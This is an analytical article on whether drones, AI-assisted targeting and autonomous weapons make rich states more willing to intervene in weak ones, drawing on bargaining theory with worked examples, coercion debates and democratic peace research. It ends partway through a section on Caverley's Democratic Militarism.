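# Military automation and the cost of intervention by rich states in weak ones

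## What are military automation, intervention and the cost of war?

Military automation replaces people with machines in combat tasks. It ranges from aircraft that a crew flies from another continent to weapons that attack without a person's order. The best-known machines are drones, which are aircraft, boats or vehicles with no crew on board, steered by software or by a person elsewhere. The United States has used armed drones mostly against opponents far weaker than itself, such as militant groups in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. In February 2026 it used a new kind of cheap attack drone against Iran.

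A government that sends soldiers abroad takes a political risk, because some of them may die and voters may turn against the war. Using machines in place of soldiers reduces that risk. Critics fear that leaders will attack weak countries more readily once few of their own people can get hurt. Others doubt this, because governments could strike from a safe distance long before drones existed, and a drone may only carry out a strike that a bomber would have made anyway. Part of the disagreement arises because people group together machines that do different things.

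### From remote control to autonomous weapons

Remote control is the lowest level of automation. It takes the aircrew out of danger but leaves some of the ground crew within the enemy's reach. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, flew its first operational mission over Afghanistan in September 2007. Its pilots and sensor operators sat at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, while other staff launched, recovered and maintained it at deployed bases, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *September 25, 2007*. Unmanned aircraft can still need many people. Sauer and Schörnig (2012), in *Killer drones*, cite an estimate that a single Reaper, or its smaller predecessor the Predator, needs as many as 170 people to launch, command and repair it and to process its images.

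A one-way attack drone destroys itself on its target, so it makes no return journey. The American model is LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System. It costs around $35,000, according to Defense News' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026); a Reaper costs about $30 million. Crews can launch it from a catapult, a rocket-assisted rail or a vehicle, according to Small Wars Journal's *U.S. Deploys One-Way-Attack Drone Force To The Middle East* (2025). In December 2025 they launched one from a warship in the Arabian Gulf for the first time, as NAVCENT announced in *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea for First Time*. The unit that operates the drones reportedly has about two dozen people, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Uses Shahed-Class Strike Drone in First Combat Deployment*.

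LUCAS changes soldiers' safety less than its low price suggests, because cruise missiles already let a ship hit a distant target without risking a pilot. Cheap drones add quantity, since a commander can fire many of them without using up a small stock of expensive missiles. LUCAS was also only one part of the opening attack on Iran. In a statement quoted by Task & Purpose, US Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, said the attack used precision munitions launched from air, land and sea as well as one-way drones.

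The next step, AI-assisted target selection, takes nobody out of danger, because the analysts whose work it speeds up mostly sat far from the fighting already. The best-known American example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. Its software marks objects such as vehicles and buildings in drone video and other imagery, and people decide how to act on them. The same staff can review more images and propose more targets in a day, which may greatly affect how many strikes a government can carry out, but not how many of its soldiers die in them.

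An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Existing examples, according to Sauer and Schörnig, include the American Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends against incoming missiles, and fixed border sentries in South Korea and Israel. Phalanx is automated because a human gunner would react too slowly. A sentry gun can also take a guard out of the line of fire. Remotely controlled aircraft already keep pilots away from the fighting, so making them autonomous does not protect more pilots. It does let one person oversee several aircraft at once, which Sauer and Schörnig describe as a shift from pilots "in the loop" to supervisors "on the loop". By contrast, infantry still fight in person, and how far machines could replace them is a question about future forces.

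The word "autonomous" causes confusion. Small Wars Journal calls LUCAS "largely autonomous", which may mean only that it flies itself. A drone that steers itself to coordinates a person has entered flies automatically, but a person has still chosen the target.

### Intervention against a weaker opponent

An intervention is a state's use of force on another country's territory, against that country's government or an armed group there. It is asymmetric when the opponent is much weaker. Size and wealth give a rough measure of weakness, but whether the opponent can hit back matters more to an attacker. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, a book of survey experiments on American opinion, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) argue that drones reduce the cost of war most for a state whose enemy can neither destroy them nor easily impose other costs. They judge that this holds for many of the conflicts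 in which the United States has used armed drones against militants since 2002.

Iran is a poor example of the weak side in an asymmetric intervention. It is far poorer than the United States, and its air defences could not keep American weapons out. But it is a regional power with its own arms industry, and the American LUCAS drone is a copy of its Shahed-136. DroneXL (2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards answered the strikes of February 2026 with a broad wave of missiles and drones. Evidence from Iran therefore concerns interventions against relatively strong opponents, and should be applied to a village in Yemen only with caution, as should evidence from Yemen to Iran.

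### What an intervention costs

A state that intervenes faces several kinds of cost. Its soldiers may die, and it spends money. Its leaders risk political costs at home, such as lost support, lost elections or a fight with the legislature. Laws may also restrict the use of force. In the US, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end unauthorised "hostilities" after 60 days. The enemy may retaliate. The attack may also harm civilians in the target country, which can reduce support for the attacker at home and abroad.

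Automation can most plausibly reduce deaths among the attacker's own soldiers, and through them the political cost of intervention. Walsh and Schulzke use the term *pilot invulnerability* for the capacity of drones to win on the battlefield while keeping one's own personnel at minimal risk. This protection increases with the distance between the weapon's operator and the enemy. A gunner with long-range artillery is safer than a mortar crew, and a drone pilot thousands of miles away is safer than either. The drones themselves tend to be slow and easy to shoot down, but an enemy could destroy every one the United States owns without killing a single American pilot.

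Their other property is *selectivity*, the ability to identify and hit a well-defined target, such as one vehicle or one man, with little harm to people nearby. Before drones, commanders usually had to trade selectivity against the safety of their crews, because a pilot who flies low sees better but is easier to hit. A drone can circle for hours while its operators check who is in a house, then fire a fairly small missile. Walsh and Schulzke argue that drones are distinctive because they improve on crewed aircraft in both selectivity and crew safety at once.

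The claim about selectivity is the weaker of the two. Sauer and Schörnig note that estimates of civilian deaths from drone strikes along the Afghan–Pakistani border vary wildly, and they take these estimates as evidence that the weapons distinguished civilians from combatants less well than their supporters had hoped. A missile that lands exactly where its operator aimed it still kills the wrong people if the intelligence was wrong. A one-way drone that flies to fixed coordinates also keeps its operators safe, but it does not watch the target for hours before striking.

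The price of a single drone doesn't show whether drones save money overall. Walsh and Schulzke expect savings mainly because drones need fewer large bases near the war, which also reduces dependence on allies who may demand concessions for their help. But each Reaper takes 170 people to operate and support. A disposable drone at $35,000 looks like a better bargain, at least before counting the cost of the enemy's response.

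Reducing the risk to soldiers may also reduce the legal obstacles to intervention. During the 2011 air campaign in Libya, the Obama administration argued that it did not need Congress's authorisation under the War Powers Resolution. According to Sauer and Schörnig, part of its case was that the operation was limited and involved no American ground troops, and so carried no risk of American casualties.

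Of the costs of intervention, retaliation is the one that automation reduces least, and automation may even increase it. A state that removes its pilots from the battlefield still has bases, ships, embassies and cities that an enemy can attack. Sauer and Schörnig, drawing on the legal scholar Paul Kahn, warn that an enemy with no opposing soldiers within reach has more reason to turn to terrorism. They also ask whether an off-duty drone pilot, driving home in civilian clothes, is a legitimate target.

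### Safe, distant force before drones

After the First World War, Britain had to hold Iraq with an overstretched army and little money, so it turned to aircraft. According to an April 1919 report, reproduced by Global Policy Forum, bombing had dealt with one tribal revolt after another, and the army was "saved from marching many weary miles over bad country and sustaining casualties". In October 1922, under a policy called air control, the Royal Air Force took over military command of the territory with eight squadrons, some armoured cars and a modest number of British and locally recruited troops. This cost a fraction of what a large garrison would have cost.

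The RAF said its bombing worked remarkably well, but Walsh and Schulzke report that later assessments of such campaigns, British and American, found that bombing from crewed aircraft did little to the rebels or even strengthened them. In BBC News' *The 1920s British air bombing campaign in Iraq*, the historian Priya Satia argues that cultural and geographical stereotypes did as much as cost to persuade Britain that bombing Iraq was justified. If Satia is right, strong states bomb weak ones partly because it is cheap and partly because of their ideas about the people who live there.

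The reasoning was similar in Vietnam. *Lightning in a Bottle* (Whitmore 2017) cites the historian Guenter Lewy's view that air power appealed to Washington largely because it was cheap and low in risk compared with sending ground troops against the North. But the air war still put crews at risk. North Vietnam shot down many aircraft, and by the end it held 591 American prisoners, mostly aircrew, whom it agreed to return in exchange for a complete American withdrawal.

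The United States also flew drones there. The Lightning Bug was a Firebee, a jet-powered target drone, converted to take photographs. A transport aircraft released it from under the wing, it followed a programmed route, and a helicopter caught it in mid-air as it came down by parachute. Ehrhard (2010), in *Air Force UAVs*, counts more than 3,500 combat sorties by Air Force drones in the war, the last on 30 April 1975, the day Saigon fell. Officials did not publicly acknowledge the flights until 1973.

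The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Planes without Pilots* credits the Firebee drones with photographing dangerous areas "without risking aircrews". Ehrhard thinks they saved few airmen's lives, because commanders would not have sent crewed aircraft to the places the drones went, such as Hanoi under cloud in December 1972, and crewed aircraft still flew most of the reconnaissance elsewhere. On this account, the drones' benefit was photographs that nobody would otherwise have had. Something similar happened during President Johnson's bombing pause of 1965–66, when he halted air raids to give diplomacy a chance but reconnaissance flights continued. Trench Art's *American Drones ‘Shot Down’ Enemy Fighters Over North Vietnam* records that 16 drones were lost in 24 missions. It is hard to imagine a president accepting such losses among pilots during a peace gesture.

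Ehrhard's point also applies outside reconnaissance. A machine that replaces a soldier who would have gone anyway saves a life without otherwise changing the mission. But a machine can also make possible a mission that no one would have ordered with a person on board, which increases the use of force. The worry about drones and weak states depends on how often they lead to these additional missions.

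Saving money was not the reason for the programme either. In 1969 the low-altitude drones alone cost $100 million to buy and another $250 million to operate and maintain, and Ehrhard calls it a persistent myth that such sophisticated drones are cheap. The Air Force had abandoned them by 1980. American politicians remained sensitive to even a few casualties. Congress later put the military's drone projects under a single office, partly out of frustration over the deaths of one F-111 bomber crew in the 1986 raid on Libya.

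By the late 1990s the United States could attack from a distance without armed drones. In 1998 it fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda targets in Sudan and Afghanistan after the bombing of two of its embassies. In 1999 NATO fought Serbia over Kosovo for 78 days from the air and lost nobody in combat. Its pilots were less accurate because, as Sauer and Schörnig note, they had to stay above a minimum height to avoid Serbian anti-aircraft fire. The Predator, then an unarmed surveillance drone, could fly lower, but it could not mark a target for other aircraft. Air commanders at a headquarters in Vicenza, Italy, watched its video and tried to steer pilots to a Serbian tank by describing the landscape around it, which frustrated both the commanders and the pilots.

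The Air Force fitted a laser designator to the Predator that spring, and in June 2000 General John Jumper ordered engineers to arm it with the Hellfire, an anti-tank missile. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) describes how this happened. In the autumn of 2000, crews flying unarmed Predators over Afghanistan twice thought they had Osama bin Laden in view, but both times the authorities could not organise a strike in time.

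On 7 October 2001, the first night of the American war in Afghanistan, a crew in a control station in the car park of CIA headquarters in Virginia followed the Taliban leader Mullah Omar from his house in Kandahar to a compound in the countryside. On orders from General Tommy Franks, they fired a Hellfire missile that destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, probably bodyguards. Armed forces could already attack from a safe distance, but the ability to watch one man for hours and shoot within moments from the other side of the world was new. It also made force easier to sustain. The cruise missile attacks of 1998 were over too quickly to undermine al-Qaeda, Walsh and Schulzke observe, whereas the drone campaigns that followed lasted years and included hundreds of strikes.

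## Why might cheaper force lead to more intervention?

Governments might attack more often when attacking costs them less, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls. But cheaper weapons also strengthen threats. A government normally attacks to get something, such as territory, a change of policy or an end to a militant group's raids, and it could try to get the same thing by threatening to attack. If the weaker side gives in, there is no intervention. Political scientists use bargaining theory to work out when cheaper weapons lead to fighting and when they lead to concessions.

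### Why states fight when they could make a deal

The standard version of the theory comes from the political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, and it ends in some settlement. If the two governments could agree on that settlement at the start, both would avoid those losses. Fearon therefore argues that an explanation of a war must show why the two sides could not find a deal that both preferred to fighting, not just that a government expected its gains from the war to exceed its losses.

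In his example, two people divide $100. They can agree on a split or fight at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each of them: $50 on average, less the $20. Both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30, and these splits make up the bargaining range. If fighting costs only $5 each, it is worth $45, and the range shrinks to the splits between $45 and $55. If only one person can fight for $5, that person holds out for at least $45 while the other still settles for $30, so the range shrinks from one end, to splits that give the first person between $45 and $70.

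As long as fighting costs something, some settlements remain that both sides would prefer to war, so neither cheap force nor an imbalance of power can cause a war by itself. An essay from IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, explains that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war.

Walsh and Schulzke apply the theory to weapons. Nuclear weapons made war between their owners enormously expensive, which widened the range of deals both sides would prefer to war and, many scholars think, prevented wars. Drones make war cheaper and so narrow that range. When the range is narrow, any other obstacle to a deal is more likely to lead to war.

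One of the two main obstacles Fearon identifies is private information. A government knows better than its opponent how much it would endure to win, and it has reason to exaggerate. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight, because Russia would have issued it even if it were bluffing. Weak states have the same difficulty convincing strong ones. Fearon suggests that small nations such as the Finns or the Chechens may fight a losing war partly to show that they are hard to subjugate.

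The other obstacle is that nobody can force a state to keep its promises. Suppose a weak state is growing stronger, perhaps because it is buying missiles. Both sides might prefer a deal in which it promises never to use its new strength to demand more, but the strong state has no reason to believe the promise and may attack while it still has the advantage. In Fearon's model it attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

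Here p₁ is the weak state's chance of winning a war this year and p₂ is its chance from next year on. The strong state's cost of war is c, measured in years' worth of the disputed prize, and δ is how much a government values next year compared with this one. When war costs the strong state less, it will attack to prevent a smaller rise in the weak state's chance of winning. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the weak state has a 10% chance of winning today. If war would cost the strong state five years' worth of the prize, it attacks only if the weak state's chance is about to rise above roughly 17%, but if war would cost one year's worth, that threshold falls to roughly 12%.

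### A single demand

Private information can also lead a strong state to demand too much, and a simplified version of Fearon's model can be used to calculate how often. Two states dispute a prize, such as control of a province, that is worth 1 to each of them. The strong state demands a share x. The weak state either accepts and keeps the rest or goes to war, and the winner takes everything. The strong state would win with probability p = 0.8, and war would cost it c. Only the weak state knows what war would cost the weak state. The strong state knows only that this cost is equally likely to be any value between 0 and C = 0.4.

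If the weak state fights, it wins one time in five, so fighting is worth 0.2 minus its cost of war. If it accepts a demand of x, it keeps 1 − x. It therefore fights when its cost of war is below x − 0.8, the amount by which the demand exceeds the strong state's chance of winning. A demand of 0.8 never leads to war, but a demand of 0.9 does so with a probability of 25%, the probability that the weak state's cost is below 0.1.

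The strong state has to decide how far above 0.8 to go. Call this excess d. The chance of war is then d/C. If the strong state asks for slightly more, it gains the extra amount whenever the weak state accepts, which has a probability of 1 − d/C. But asking for more also makes war more likely, by the extra amount divided by C. A war that replaces a deal costs the strong state d + c, because the deal would have brought it p + d and the war brings it p − c on average. At the best demand, the gain from asking for a little more exactly equals the loss:

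1 − d/C = (d + c)/C

Solving this gives d = (C − c)/2, so the best demand is p + (C − c)/2 and the chance of war is (1 − c/C)/2.

If war would cost the strong state 0.3, its best demand is 0.85 and the chance of war is 12.5%. If drones cut that cost to 0.05, the best demand rises to 0.975 and the chance of war to about 44%. The strong state demands more because it has less to lose if it asks for too much, even though it is no more hostile and the weak state is no more stubborn.

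Automation may also make war worse for the target, for example if machines can find its forces more easily or strike them for months. If C rises to 0.8, the formula gives a demand of 1.175, but the strong state cannot take more than the whole prize, so it demands 1. The weak state fights only if its cost is below 0.2, and the chance of war falls to 25%.

| Strong state's cost of war (c) | Weak state's highest possible cost (C) | Best demand | Chance of war | What the weak state keeps if it gives in |
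|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 12.5% | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.975 | about 44% | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 1 | 25% | nothing |

The peace in the last row is bad for the weak state, which surrenders everything three times out of four. It also depends on the strong state having nothing left to demand. If the strong state could demand more, the chance of war would be about 47%.

The strong state can't demand more than the whole prize, and this limit matters most when the target is very weak. Suppose the strong state would win 95% of the time, and C is again 0.4. If war costs it 0.3, its best choice is already to demand the whole prize, and the chance of war is 12.5%. Cutting that cost to 0.05 changes neither the demand nor the chance of war. In this model, cheaper force adds more wars against opponents with some chance of winning than against nearly helpless ones.

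Fearon's proof covers a broad family of cost distributions, not just the one in which every cost is equally likely. In all of them, there is some risk of war once the strong state's own cost is low enough. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) reaches a similar result for a government and rebels who must divide resources before they know exactly how well armed each side will be. The less destructive war is, the less uncertainty it takes to prevent a peaceful division.

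### Interests that were not worth a war

In the example above, the strong state was always willing to fight if the weak state refused. But if the interest at stake is small enough, the strong state will not be willing to fight, and the weak state can ignore its threats. In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager (2019) write the condition for being willing to fight as pv − c > 0, where p is the chance of winning, v is the value of the prize and c is the cost of war.

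Suppose a strong state has an interest worth 0.1, or a tenth as much as the whole province. With an 80% chance of winning, it would gain 0.08 on average from a war over that interest, before subtracting the cost of fighting. A threat to fight is therefore not credible if the war costs 0.3, but it becomes credible if the cost falls to 0.05, because the state would then expect a net gain of 0.03. The same fall in cost reduces the smallest interest worth a war from 0.375 to about 0.06.

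The weak state may well concede. If it also values the interest at 0.1, its losses in a war could be up to four times the value of what it would be defending, and the chance of war in the model is 5%. If it values the interest four times as much as the strong state does, the chance is 20%. Weak states often do value such interests more, since a strip of border country may matter far more to the people who live there than to a distant power. Both chances are low, but when war was expensive the strong state would not have raised the issue at all.

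Sterbenz and Trager expect states with autonomous weapons to make more threats over minor issues. People usually attribute American involvement in Pakistan, Afghanistan and Yemen to the "War on Terror". Sterbenz and Trager suggest, as an idea for others to test, that the low cost of using drones may also have contributed.

### How a weak state knows that a threat is real

So far the strong state has been uncertain about the weak one. Sterbenz and Trager mostly consider the opposite problem, in which the weak state does not know how much the strong state cares, and any state would like to win concessions by bluffing. Earlier theorists concluded that a threat is convincing when it involves a sacrifice that a bluffer would not accept. A leader can make the sacrifice in advance, for example by moving an army to the border, or arrange to face a penalty for backing down, for example by making the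 threat in public so that voters will see any retreat.

Sterbenz and Trager argue that a strong state can make a convincing threat with less effort when it would lose little by fighting. Moving some autonomous weapons to the border may be enough to show that it is prepared to fight. They point out that the United States carried out 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 without a pilot casualty. Those drones had remote pilots, so the evidence is about keeping crews out of danger rather than about machines that choose their own targets.

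Sterbenz and Trager also think that autonomous weapons remove some useful signals. Sending soldiers into danger as a signal looks disproportionate when machines could do the job. Private diplomacy also becomes less informative. A private demand is convincing partly because it risks provoking the other side to arm itself, find allies or strike first. A very strong state has little to fear from these responses, so others learn little from its private warnings about how much it cares. Sterbenz and Trager borrow the name "Goliath's Curse" for this problem.

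A strong state can still rely on its reputation for carrying out threats. Relying on reputation increases the risk of war, because a government that has staked its reputation finds it harder to compromise, and the weak state has its own reputation to protect. Sterbenz and Trager acknowledge that reputations also help states understand what others will fight for, but they expect more wars on balance.

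This part of the argument is less convincing than the point about minor interests. A strong state has little need to stake its reputation on a threat that is credible because carrying it out costs almost nothing. Reputation matters more when the state threatens something much more expensive than the weapons it has sent.

Military automation would probably change little between states of similar strength. War with an enemy that can devastate a country's cities would still be dangerous, however cheap the attacker's weapons were. A government that wanted to prove it was serious about such a war would still have to put its own people at risk, and doing so might become an even stronger signal as machines take over more of the fighting.

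### Weak resolve or staying power?

Thomas Schelling, whose work shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, held that a commitment persuades an enemy when the side making it accepts serious risk or gives up the option of backing down. Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, sets out his reasoning before disputing it. An army that burns the bridge behind it shows the enemy that it can't retreat. American troops stationed in Germany during the Cold War were there to deter a Soviet invasion rather than to win a ground war, since an invasion would have killed them and brought the United States into the war. By this logic, sending a drone is a weak signal of resolve, because a government that hardly cared could send one too.

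Zegart replies that a costly signal may show that a government is willing to start a fight, but not to continue it. Voters are less likely to keep supporting a war that kills many of their own soldiers, and the enemy knows this. Ground wars are also expensive, and she cites an estimate of $2.1 million a year for each American deployed in Afghanistan. A state with drones can credibly threaten to attack "all day long, with no risk to me". Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* describes her later work, in which she adds that the certainty of precise punishment can affect an adversary's psychology.

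Gartzke's *Blood and robots* (2019) takes a view closer to Schelling's. A state that sends machines shows how much it wants to avoid casualties, and it may have joined the conflict only because machines put fewer of its people at risk. Its enemy can reasonably guess that it would leave after modest losses, as the United States left Somalia after militiamen killed 18 Americans in Mogadishu. The state can replace its machines, so shooting them down may achieve little, and the enemy has one more reason to attack civilians instead.

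For coercion to work, the target must also believe that the strikes will stop if it complies. An article co-written by J. Wesley Hutto, quoted in Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), argues that drones make it harder to give both credible assurances of restraint and clear threats. Militants have little reason to think that good behaviour will keep them safe from a drone that watches constantly and can strike at little risk to its owner. The article concludes that armed drones are poor tools for coercion in counterterrorism, even though they can badly damage terrorist organisations.

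Part of the disagreement between Zegart and Gartzke disappears once we specify what the strong state is threatening. A threat to continue drone strikes is believable because continuing costs little, but drones do not make a threat to invade if the strikes fail any more credible. The outcome therefore depends on whether strikes alone hurt the target enough to make it give in. Gartzke doubts that they often will. Bombing in 1991 wrecked Saddam Hussein's palaces but did not make him withdraw from Kuwait.

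If the target can endure the strikes and the attacker can afford to continue them, neither has much reason to stop. The long American drone campaigns fit this explanation better than the idea that a believable threat produces a quick settlement. Gartzke predicts that such conflicts will become more frequent but less decisive.

### More interventions, or interventions in different places?

Gartzke also expects automation to prevent some conflicts. When a technologically advanced state cares about an issue and would clearly win, its opponents should give in. But the same state may use force in places it previously considered marginal. He writes that automation "should relocate contests" more than it changes their number. His slides, *Democracy and Robots*, predict a rise in "brush wars" between unequal powers and a "tendency toward intervention against marginal targets", but describe the net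 effect as uncertain, partly because some targets will give in.

This is hard to reconcile with his unqualified claim that conflict will become more frequent. The worked example favours the more cautious position. Cheaper force made war more likely when the target had some chance of winning and its own costs stayed the same. War became less likely again when the target's costs also rose, and cheaper force made no difference when the target was nearly helpless. The prediction about marginal targets holds up better, since cheaper force always lowers the smallest stake worth fighting for. A count of all wars could miss this effect, because interventions in places of little value to the attacker might increase while larger wars became rarer.

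*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) warns that more frequent wars could kill more people overall even if each one killed fewer. In the example, the chance of war rose from 12.5% to about 44%, so wars became three and a half times as frequent. Total deaths would fall only if each war killed less than about 29% as many people as before. Machines might reduce deaths that much among the attacker's soldiers, but there is no obvious reason to expect the same for the people being attacked.

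### What the model leaves out

In the model, the strong state always has someone to bargain with. A government can hand over a share of a province, but a militant group hiding from drones often receives no offer, and the attacker may want to destroy it rather than persuade it. The group then cannot avoid strikes by conceding, and the strong state attacks whenever pv − c > 0. The strong state may instead direct its demand to the government of the country where the militants live, but that government may be unable to control them. Leaving out these cases matters a great deal for the drone campaigns of the past two decades, because the possibility of concession is the main reason to think that cheaper force might not increase intervention.

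Fearon's model also assumes that peace costs nothing. Coe, in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, argues that peace sometimes leaves both sides worse off than war would. A strong state might, for instance, have to pay for patrols and bases year after year to contain a hostile neighbour. In such cases, cheaper force can eliminate the bargaining range, not just narrow it, by making an attack cheaper than keeping the peace. Automation may also make patrols cheaper, which would favour peace.

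*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, which breaks out partly by chance, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. The 44% in the example is a probability of this kind. No single drone campaign can confirm or refute the theory, and a fair test would compare how often states use force before and after force becomes cheaper.

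The example also assumes that machines reduce the strong state's cost, c, from 0.3 to 0.05. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Sterbenz and Trager stress that cheap weapons make it cheaper to send force abroad but do not necessarily make war cheap. If the weaker side can retaliate, c may hardly fall, and the calculation changes.

Finally, the model treats each state as a single person who bears the costs of the war and receives the gains. Fearon knows this is unrealistic, because leaders may gain from a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. He considers this very important in practice but leaves it out of his analysis. The cost that matters to a president deciding whether to attack is the president's own. Replacing soldiers with machines removes a large part of that cost if voters punish leaders severely for soldiers' deaths, but changes little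 if voters hardly notice them.

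## Does the democratic peace depend on voters paying for war?

The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a state whose citizens had to consent to a war would be slow to declare one, because they would have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and live with the debt. A monarch, he wrote, gives up none of his banquets, hunts or country houses, and can decide on war "as on a pleasure party". Kant was writing about republics, by which he meant representative governments with separate executives and legislatures. These are close to what people now call democracies.

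Drones take away some of citizens' reasons to hesitate before a war. Voters whose country fights with machines on another continent don't have to fight or repair any damage, which makes their position more like that of Kant's monarch. How much this matters depends on why they hesitated. Kant wrote only that citizens would be "very cautious". The political scientist Ernst-Otto Czempiel took this to mean that war would vanish if citizens had to agree to it. Sauer and Schörnig think Kant was describing people who weigh a war's benefits against its burdens, and who might choose a war of aggression if the burdens were acceptable.

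### Peace between democracies, war with others

Modern research on the subject took off with Doyle's *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs* (1983). It listed the world's liberal states since the eighteenth century, defined as independent countries with private property, legal rights for citizens and representative government. They had fought many wars, but no two securely established liberal states had fought each other. Doyle did not count the war between Peru and Ecuador as an exception, because it came within three years of each country's becoming liberal, before liberal habits could take root. War between any two particular states is rare, so its absence is weaker evidence than it seems. Doyle gave more weight to the peace having lasted almost two centuries, including among many neighbouring countries, and to liberal states having ended up on the same side in the world wars.

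His list of wars also includes many that liberal states fought against much weaker opponents. Britain fought the Zulus in 1879, France fought in Indochina in 1882–84 and in Madagascar in 1894–95, and the United States fought in the Philippines from 1899 to 1902. His list of liberal states includes all three countries in those years.

Ray (1998), in *Does Democracy Cause Peace*, separates the claim that democracies are peaceful towards one another from the claim that they are less prone to war in general. Kant's argument that voters oppose war because they fear dying in it or paying for it supports the general claim, since those fears should apply whoever the enemy is. If they explained the democratic peace, democracies would also fight fewer wars against dictatorships and tribal kingdoms. Some researchers find democracies more peaceful on average than similar autocracies, but the difference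 is much less clear than the near-absence of war between democracies.

So the peace between democracies probably depends on something other than voters' costs, and cheaper weapons are unlikely to end it. This fits Doyle's observation that the peace lasted, only among liberal states, both when weapons favoured attackers and when they favoured defenders. Weak non-democracies never had that protection. If voters' costs restrain democracies at all, they do so in wars like those on Doyle's list.

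### What would stop a democracy from attacking a weak state?

*An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) explains the democratic peace by what leaders need to stay in office. Every leader depends on a "winning coalition", the group whose support they cannot do without. An autocrat can keep a small coalition loyal with private rewards, but a democratic leader needs millions of people, too many to buy off, and so has to deliver successful policies. Losing a war is therefore more dangerous for a democratic leader, who puts more resources into winning and starts only wars that look winnable. Two democracies avoid fighting each other because each would be a difficult opponent.

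Democratic leaders' reluctance to fight wars they might lose gives a weak dictatorship little protection, because they can expect to beat it. Data on up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993 fit the theory. Leaders with large coalitions were more reluctant than autocrats to go to war without overwhelming odds, but they were less selective about disputes short of war, which many drone campaigns resemble.

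In this account, leaders mainly fear defeat, so the number of soldiers who die is secondary. But voters may use deaths to judge whether a war is being lost. Sauer and Schörnig point out that victory is hard to define in wars against insurgents, and that public opinion may turn suddenly when casualties rise without visible progress. A drone campaign can fail for years without the casualties that might turn opinion against it.

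The other explanation concerns norms. Doyle argues that liberal states respect one another's independence because each government represents free citizens. A dictatorship has no such claim to respect. Its treatment of its own people may even give a democracy a reason to attack, and Sauer and Schörnig call humanitarian intervention a typically democratic kind of war. If norms explain the peace, a war without casualties for the attacker would be no more legitimate than any other, and the only norms protecting the weak state would be those against harming its civilians.

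Both explanations have gaps. *Selectorate theory*, a set of university course notes on the 1999 article, summarises its argument that norms could not account for colonial conquest or covert operations against fellow democracies, and that older institutional theories mostly just asserted that democratic leaders were more constrained. Voters may also have something to gain from conquest. *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) compares the citizens of a colonialist democracy with an autocrat. Each citizen receives less because the gains are shared among more people, but also loses less in a defeat than an autocrat who is thrown out of office. Which effect is stronger depends partly on the cost of war, which automation changes.

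### Why democracies like drones

In 2011, 34 countries owned medium or heavy drones, and Sauer and Schörnig counted 24 of them as democracies. One obvious reason is that democracies tend to be rich. Sauer and Schörnig doubt that technology and money fully explain the pattern, because even the American defence budget has limits. In 2004 the US Army cancelled the Comanche, a fast, stealthy helicopter, in favour of drones that were slow and easy to detect.

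Sauer and Schörnig start with three traits that researchers have used to explain why democracies are peaceful. Democratic governments prefer not to spend heavily on the military in peacetime. Their voters tolerate few casualties, especially in wars that are not about national survival. Democracies also value individual rights and the laws of war. Each trait can also make drones attractive, because drones seem cheap, keep crews out of danger and are expected to strike precisely. Sauer and Schörnig call this an "antinomy", a term they take from the political scientist Harald Müller for a premise that supports both a conclusion and its opposite. For example, voters who would oppose a war because it would kill their own soldiers may accept it if drones do the fighting.

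Before armed drones, governments could protect their soldiers by hiring private contractors, or by bombing from the air while local allies fought on the ground. The sociologist Martin Shaw, whose work Sauer and Schörnig draw on, calls this risk-transfer war. Governments fighting this way try above all to keep casualties among their own troops low, and their chance of doing so under public scrutiny strongly affects whether they fight at all. The danger shifts to others, as when NATO pilots flew high over Serbia to avoid anti-aircraft fire and their less accurate bombing put the people below at greater risk. Sauer and Schörnig cite research suggesting that democracies spare enemy civilians only while they are confident of winning with few losses of their own.

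Drones seem to offer a way out of this trade-off, which is why Sauer and Schörnig call them an apparent "silver bullet" for democratic leaders. But they expect the advantages to reverse over time. Democracies pay to develop the technology, and rivals then copy it cheaply. Leaders support missions they would have rejected if more lives were at risk, and competition between states that own drones makes war more likely. As weapons react faster, people have less time to intervene, and it becomes harder to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing. Sauer and Schörnig expect democracies to end up with more wars against non-democracies, more expensive rivalries and weapons that conflict with their own principles.

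The prediction about copying has held up well, and technology now moves both ways between democracies and autocracies, since the American LUCAS drone copies an autocracy's design. The central claim, that drones make democracies more willing to attack, has less support. Sauer and Schörnig derive it mainly from theory and deliberately leave aside how particular states buy and use drones. Their figures on drone ownership can't separate the effect of democracy from that of wealth. The same interests could also lead to restraint, as Sauer and Schörnig acknowledge when they hope that open debate will persuade democracies to limit these weapons.

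### Making other people pay

Kant assumed that citizens share the costs of war. In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), the political scientist Jonathan Caverley examines what happens when they don't. He focuses on the median voter, the voter with the middle income, whose support usually decides a majority vote. In an unequal country this voter earns less than the average, because a few very high incomes pull the average up. If people pay tax in proportion to income, the median voter pays less than an equal share of the military's cost but gets the same protection as everyone else.

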